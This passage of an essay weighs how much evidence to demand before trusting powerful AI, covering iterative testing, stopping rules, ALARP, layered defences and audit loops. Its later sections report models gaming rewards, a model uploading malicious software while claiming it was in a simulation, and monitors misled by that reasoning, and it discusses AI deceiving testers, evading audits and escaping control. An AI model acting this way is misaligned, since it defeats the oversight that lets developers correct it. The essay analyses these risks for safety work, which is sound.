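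A commenter on that essay replied that danger need not rise in proportion to ability and could stay near zero for many versions before climbing steeply. In the commenter's example, GPT-6 seems harmless, but GPT-6.2, only slightly more capable, deceives its testers and secretly interferes with the training of its successors.

Gradual progress may also be fast. Christiano thinks the world could become unrecognisable within years, possibly months, of feeling a large impact from AI. Another commenter says Christiano told them he gave only a 40% chance to a slow transition, in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Christiano also expects companies to be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't make them solve it in time.

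Byrnes thinks his argument holds no matter how gradual progress is. He compares the situation to the fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. If a bomb of a certain size might do that, he says, it doesn't help to explode one a tenth as powerful, then one two tenths as powerful, and so on.

That depends on what the experimenters measure. If they record only that the air did not burn, they learn that the danger point is above the size they tested, but not whether the next size up is safe. But the Los Alamos physicists had calculated how fast hot air would lose energy compared with how fast it would gain it. If they could measure that ratio with smaller bombs, results of 8, then 6, then 4 as the bombs got bigger would show it falling towards 1, the point at which a fire could spread. Results that matched their predictions would give them more reason to trust the calculation for the full-sized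 bomb.

AI is also easier to test than the atmosphere in one way, because an AI can try to escape control and fail, and people can learn from that, whereas the atmosphere would have burned completely or not at all. It is harder to test in another way, because an AI with the wrong goals might behave well in small tests so that it can act on those goals later, which nitrogen cannot do. How much warning people get therefore depends partly on how likely success must be before the AI acts. If it acts as soon as it has a 1% chance, 99 out of 100 attempts will fail and give it away, compared with only one in ten if it waits for a 90% chance.

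Byrnes's analogy is a good reply to a developer who only counts harmless releases. It is a weaker reply to one who can measure something that changes before the danger arrives, but nobody has yet found a measurement of an AI's motives as clear as the physicists' ratio.

### Shortening the steps in the dark

Another proposal starts from the premise that every technical plan for superintelligence relies on a step that can't be tested in advance. Theorists, experimenters and people who study the insides of neural networks all work on substitutes for the real problem and have to hope that their results carry over. The proposer agrees with Wentworth that people will probably fail if they can't iterate, but objects that Wentworth treats the ability to iterate as fixed, when people can change it. They can make a method more likely to carry over, perhaps by finding out why it works. They can also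 narrow the gap between the substitutes and the real problem by testing systems with a few superhuman abilities, under limits that would make a failure survivable.

Smaller steps don't reduce the risk by themselves. Suppose developers replace one leap with ten steps, each with a 2% chance of irreversible failure. The chance of at least one such failure is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

Now suppose nine out of ten of these failures would first show up as a recoverable accident, and developers would then correct the cause. The chance per step falls to 0.2%, and the total to about 2%. If developers only train the model not to show the problem, the total stays at 18% and they feel safer than they are.

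The number of recoverable failures also depends on the rest of the world. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for an AI developer to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would respond. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to use up many of the opportunities a rogue system would need to grow. These factors could help people survive early failures, but he agrees that people would probably lose control if extremely powerful systems with the wrong goals were already running.

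Developers also need time for repairs between the steps. If they are racing against rivals, they may manage only a few steps before the critical try, and the problem changes as their models improve. The proposal would therefore require much less political and economic competition over AI, and its proposer concedes that the only truly safe plan is not to build superintelligence. A similar idea is to start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations, and iterate carefully until it accepts correction everywhere. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* explores whether this could work, but adds that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and probably fail.

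### What evidence could settle

Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes broadly accept all four parts of the argument. Their critics reject different parts, and different observations bear on each.

| Part of the argument | Who disputes it | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A failure could be irreversible | Christiano accepts this, but thinks a sudden defeat after a single failure is very unlikely | How quickly people detect and stop escaped AI agents as the agents become more capable |
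| Nobody can rehearse the dangerous conditions | People who hope to build convincing false opportunities to take over | Whether models behave differently when they have clues that an opportunity is false |
| Methods must survive a large shift | Christiano and *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* | Whether methods that work on one model still work on the next without repairs |
| Today's methods will probably fail | Christiano, who says that mostly nobody knows how hard the problem is | Whether faults that training seemed to remove come back in unfamiliar situations |

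Whether methods keep working from one model to the next is the easiest of these observations to collect. If they have done so 20 times, and an assessor began with no view of how often they would, the rule used earlier for a developer's track record gives a 21/22 chance, or about 95%, that they work on the next model. The chance that they work on all of the next 20 is 21/41, or about 51%.

Even the lower figure would narrowly satisfy Yudkowsky's request for better than even odds. But the calculation assumes that the next models resemble the first 20. None of those had a real chance of taking control, so the first model that does would differ from all of them in the most important way.

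## How much proof to demand: perfectionism against good enough

Gathering more evidence takes time and money, so people who approve a design need some idea of when they have enough. The economist Herbert Simon studied a simpler version of this problem in the 1950s. He pointed out that people seldom look for the best option, because comparing every option takes too long. They set a standard and accept the first option that meets it, which he called *satisficing*. For example, a family that wants three bedrooms for under £300,000 can buy the first such house it finds.

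The family can count the bedrooms before it pays. An engineer often can't see beforehand whether a design meets her standard, so she accepts the first design that passes her checks. Suppose 20% of the candidates are adequate, and her checks pass all of those and one in ten of the rest. The chance that the first design to pass is adequate is

0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 71%.

If she raises the standard so that only 2% of designs meet it but keeps the same checks, the chance that her chosen design meets the standard falls to 17%.

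### When to stop checking

A reasonable stopping rule is to go on checking while the expected harm that another round would avert exceeds the cost of the delay. Write q for the chance that the design has a dangerous fault, d for the chance that another round finds the fault if there is one, H for the harm it would do, and C for the cost of the round, including what users lose by waiting. The engineer should continue while

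q × d × H > C.

In the first case, the failure is recoverable. A chain of shops has a new payment program with a 20% chance of a fault that would lose the shops $2 million before programmers repaired it. A month of checks costs $100,000 and, if there is a fault, has a 50% chance of finding it. Each month of checks that finds nothing makes a fault less likely, so another month of checks is worth less.

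| Clean months so far | Chance of a fault | Expected harm averted by another month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | $200,000 |
| 1 | 11.1% | $111,000 |
| 2 | 5.9% | $59,000 |

The shops should start using the program after two clean months, although there is still a one in 17 chance that it has the fault.

Suppose the program controls the gates of a dam, and the fault would destroy a town, a loss the owners value at $20 billion. With everything else the same, the engineer should keep checking until there have been 15 clean months in total, when the chance of a fault is about one in 130,000. Harm 10,000 times as great justifies less than eight times as much checking, because each clean month halves the odds of a fault.

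That result assumes the checks can find every possible fault. If they can't detect 1% of possible faults, 15 clean months leave about a one in 400 chance of a fault, and an expected loss of $50 million. Another month of the same checks would hardly reduce it, so the engineer should stop them, but not necessarily open the dam. A different check that found half of the hidden faults would cut the expected loss by $25 million, enough to justify 250 months of delay. If no such check exists, the owners have to change the design or decide whether the dam is worth the remaining risk. The shops, by contrast, could let real use expose the fault and then repair it.

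Some people treat human extinction as an infinite loss. Under the rule, they could then never stop seeking more proof, unless delay also carried a risk of extinction. In that case, they would have to compare the two risks.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law uses a similar comparison but tilts it towards safety. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators ask for risks that are *as low as reasonably practicable*, or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the courts interpreted "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

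For example, a guard rail might cut the risk of death for each of 20 workers by one in 10,000 a year for 25 years, preventing 0.05 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, a plain comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending up to £100,000 on the rail. Under ALARP, the employer might have to spend £300,000, although the law sets no exact ratio of cost to benefit. British regulators also would not normally tolerate work that kills more than about one in 1,000 workers a year, however much it earned.

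A satisficer could stop once the risk falls to the ceiling, but an employer under ALARP has to keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it removes. The employer also has to show that nothing more was reasonably practicable, so gaps in the evidence count against the employer. ALARP's weakness is that someone has to estimate how much risk each precaution removes. For familiar dangers, inspectors can rely on established good practice instead, but a new technology has none.

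### Rockets that may explode

How much checking should come before a trial also depends on what would be lost if it failed. SpaceX builds prototypes of its Starship rocket quickly, flies them without a crew and expects to lose some. The first full rocket broke apart about four minutes after launch in April 2023, and its engines wrecked the concrete under the launch pad. The second rocket's two stages separated that November, but SpaceX then lost both. The third reached space in March 2024 but broke up on its way back. In June both stages came down under control in the sea, and in October the launch tower caught the returning booster.

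The engineers learned something about the complete rocket from each loss and could use it on the next one. NASA had only one Webb telescope, which cost about $10 billion, so anything learned from its failure would have come too late to save it.

Starship's failures were not completely recoverable either. In January and March 2025, two upper stages broke up and scattered debris near Caribbean islands, and airliners had to change course. SpaceX also works to a stricter standard when people are on board. For its Crew Dragon capsule, NASA wanted the estimated chance of losing the crew to be no higher than one in 270 per mission.

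### The Singularity Institute's plan

Yudkowsky set a much stricter standard for AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls realising in 2002 that his plans from the 1990s would have ended in disaster. He writes that only one policy could have saved him at the time: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving the safety problem would probably take longer than building a powerful AI, so the cautious group would not be first. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 30% chance, and the careful developer is 80% likely to finish first. The overall risk is 10%. If further work cuts the careful developer's own risk to 1% but also cuts its chance of finishing first to 20%, the overall risk rises to 24%.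 If the rival agreed to wait and do the same work, the overall risk would fall to 1%. Another commenter replied that there is no point in finishing sooner without knowing that the plan leads to a good outcome. That is a fair reply, because the calculation depends on the 5% estimate, which nobody can yet justify.

The argument resumed in 2013, the year the Singularity Institute (SI) changed its name to MIRI. Kaj Sotala, in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*, and a co-author described the plan as developing a perfect theory of safe AI and then building the AI before anyone else. They expected teams without that constraint to build one sooner, out of imperfect methods that happened to work. The theory's proof might be wrong. Even if it was right, the real system would need shortcuts to run on a real computer, so nobody would have proved that system safe. They preferred to work on imperfect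 safeguards as well:

formal theory: 10% chance of achieving 100% safety = 0.10

imperfect safeguards: 40% chance of achieving 40% safety = 0.16.

This treats "40% safety" as a 40% chance that things go well. Safeguards remain the better choice unless there is more than a 37.5% chance that such safeguards can never work. The institute could also try both. If each kept its chance of success and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.90 × 0.84 ≈ 24%.

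Yudkowsky replied that they had misrepresented the institute, which had never expected perfect safety. His main objection was that the 40% was an illusion. He had seen many people give a 40% chance to ideas of their own that he was sure had none. In his view, someone who is content with 40% never examines a design closely enough to discover that it will almost certainly fail. He advised people to isolate one part of the problem and look for a solution "known to work", because only that kind of search builds skill.

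Yudkowsky is probably right that a vague plan sounds more promising than a detailed one. The designers of the blood warmer overlooked its shared sensor until a reviewer asked what could make their multiplication wrong. This is a reason to examine a design as strictly as if it needed a proof, but it doesn't justify rejecting every design that lacks one. A designer who tries to find a proof and fails may discover the weak point and repair it. She may still give the design only a 40% chance of working, but she will have a better reason for the figure. Yudkowsky's certainty that other people's ideas would fail is also hard for others to check, and Sotala and his co-author had warned that people who feel 99% sure are often right closer to 70% of the time.

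The two sides were closer than they sounded. The essay granted that if the first AGI would immediately improve itself beyond anyone's control, even an unlikely proof might be the best hope. Sotala's side mainly doubted that this would happen. Someone speaking for the institute agreed that complete proofs of safety are impossible, that an AI would need several layers of protection, and that the institute's design probably wouldn't be ahead of others. A cryptography researcher who backed Yudkowsky added that proofs can fail too, citing a student who found a counterexample to a theorem in a major journal when he tried to put the theorem into practice.

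### One in a million, a billion times

Yudkowsky also had a mathematical argument. An AI that rewrites its own program might do so a billion times. If each change has an independent probability p of damaging the AI's goals, the chance of at least one damaging change in N changes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million, this is 63% for a million changes and practically 100% for a billion. To keep the risk from a billion changes below 1%, p would have to be about one in 100 billion, which nobody could show by testing.

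The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends heavily on the assumption that every change carries the same independent risk.

| Assumption | Risk over a billion changes |
|---|---|
| Every change has an independent one in a million risk | Practically 100% |
| The same, but checks find and undo 999 out of 1,000 damaging changes | 63% |
| The risk starts at one in a million, and each change is 0.1% less risky than the one before | 0.1% |
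| There is a one in a million chance that the method for making changes is flawed, and no other risk | One in a million |

Yudkowsky wanted the last row. A computer chip does almost exactly what its program specifies, so he thought exact methods might remove the separate risk from each change. A probability of perfection has the same advantage over a low failure rate. One commenter argued that an AI would try to protect its own goals, because it would be less likely to achieve them if they changed. That is a reason to expect something like the third row, but it helps only if the goals are right to begin with.

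The argument therefore supports demanding proof when a step repeats very many times and each repetition brings a new risk. The number of repetitions is small for training, since developers today train a few major models a year and check each one. But models acting as agents can take billions of actions, and the compounding risk matters if any one of those actions could be irreversible.

### Layers with the same hole

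Other commenters wanted to combine several imperfect defences, such as a sealed environment and tripwires that would reveal when something had gone wrong. One of them argued that an AI is less likely to beat two defences than one, unless both fail in exactly the same cases or one weakens the other. Another commenter replied that an AI much cleverer than people would find a single weakness that let it defeat them all. The first commenter said this reply ascribed "magical powers" to the AI, and left the discussion.

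Layering safety techniques helps less the more often they fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the risk is still 10%. If something defeats all ten at once in one case in 100, the risk is about 1%, which is a tenth of the risk with a single technique but 100 million times the risk if failures were independent.

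Dung and Mai also compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them. The three techniques that fit most easily into current practice shared almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalised from its safety training in a dangerous way. These are tentative judgements rather than measurements, but they make the figure that assumes independence very hard to believe. The first commenter was still right that imperfect layers usually add some safety.

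Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback. He thought developers should abandon their whole approach if an alarm went off, and that it would be suicidal to fix the problem and declare the AI back on track.

### Bumpers

Twelve years later, a researcher at a leading AI company proposed a careful version of what Yudkowsky had warned against. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), by Samuel Bowman, takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. The method is a loop:

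1. Developers train a model with present methods.
2. At several points they audit it in different ways, for example by examining its activations or trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training and try again differently.
4. They repeat this until the audits find nothing. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans.
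5. After release they keep monitoring the model, and return to step 3 if they have to.

Bowman thinks it unlikely that anyone will understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they will know they have succeeded. He expects developers' understanding to resemble today's machine learning more than aerospace engineering. He hopes that about six largely independent checks would catch any catastrophic fault in a model roughly as capable as a human expert, but expects them to become less reliable for much more capable models.

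He also says its main weakness is that each round of the loop selects for models that pass the audits, and some may pass by evading them. He thinks a full set of excellent checks might keep working for thousands of rounds, while two or three checks might fail after a handful.

Needing many rounds is a warning that the model that finally passes may be unsound. Suppose the audits pass every sound model and one unsound model in 100. If 20% of attempts produce a sound model, the loop takes about five attempts on average, and the model that passes is 96% likely to be sound. If only one attempt in 1,000 produces a sound model, the loop takes about 91 attempts, and the model that passes is only 9% likely to be sound.

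That calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. The danger is greater if developers train a model directly on the audit's results, because the training may hide the model's faults without fixing them. Wentworth makes the same objection to human feedback in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Developers have a better chance of telling a hidden fault from a repaired one if they can reproduce the fault at will and keep some audits out of training.

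### What Anthropic's audits caught and missed

Some faults have had simple causes. Bowman described one that survived substantial safety training until a colleague noticed that the team had left out training data it had prepared, partly because of a typing error in a configuration file. Audits can find subtler faults. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier exercise, three out of four teams discovered a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. That is a useful success rate for one check among several, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one a model develops by itself.

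The loop has also worked during real training. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 because the model had started to game its rewards, for example by addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April, Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. But people had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings, and some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to conceal evidence that the audits rely on.

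The break-ins during hacking evaluations were a harder test. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It did not discover one break-in, from January 2026, until at least August. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later ran its monitors on the record of the incident. One flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the record included the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A newer monitor, which blocks attempts to escape from a sandbox, caught the behaviour reliably.

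The same false claim accompanied the model's misbehaviour and misled the monitor, so the two layers were far from independent. Anthropic then added tests for this behaviour. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly in this case, that the situation was simulated.

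These events support part of Bowman's hypothesis, since people found the faults while they could still correct them. In the break-ins, however, the audits came only after the harm. That is tolerable while failures are recoverable, but it doesn't help on a first critical try.

Other developers run similar audits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 20 automated audits in each of 16 scenarios, or 320 per model. Audits in which the model seemed to notice the test were discarded. If all 320 counted and none found a violation, the 3/p rule would put the violation rate below about 1%. If all the audits in a scenario tended to give the same result, the 320 would count as only 16 independent audits, and the limit would be about 17%. According to the report, the audits do not establish what a model would do in deployment.

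A fuller assessment takes much longer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage its developers' work. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people, and covered nine routes to catastrophic harm in 60 pages. A company that releases a major model every few months cannot do this before each release unless it works faster or releases models less often.

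### When a strict standard helps

Strict standards are easiest to use when people can check whether something meets them. In 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI kept many computing jobs paused until it had moved them to environments that met a stricter security standard. Simon's rule works well for security standards like these because an engineer can check whether a computer blocks outgoing traffic, but nobody can yet check a model's goals in the same way.

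A strict standard can improve a design if the search for a proof exposes a flaw or leads to something simpler, like the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B. It is also worth the wait when a failure would be irreversible and further work can reduce the doubt. But it only delays an improvement if the new design is better than the one in use and people could quickly detect and undo a mistake.

Suppose an old machine kills 100 people a year. A new one has a 90% chance of killing 50 a year and a 10% chance of killing 300, so the expected number is 75. A year of either tests or use would show which figure is right, and people would then use the safer machine, with an expected 55 deaths a year. If they keep the old machine during a year of tests, 100 people die that year. If they switch now and can switch back, the expected number for that year is 75, so waiting leads to 25 more expected deaths.

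If they can't switch back, the expected number stays at 75 every year. Waiting still means 25 more deaths in the first year, but it prevents 20 in each later year, so 15 months after the tests end it has saved as many lives as it lost.
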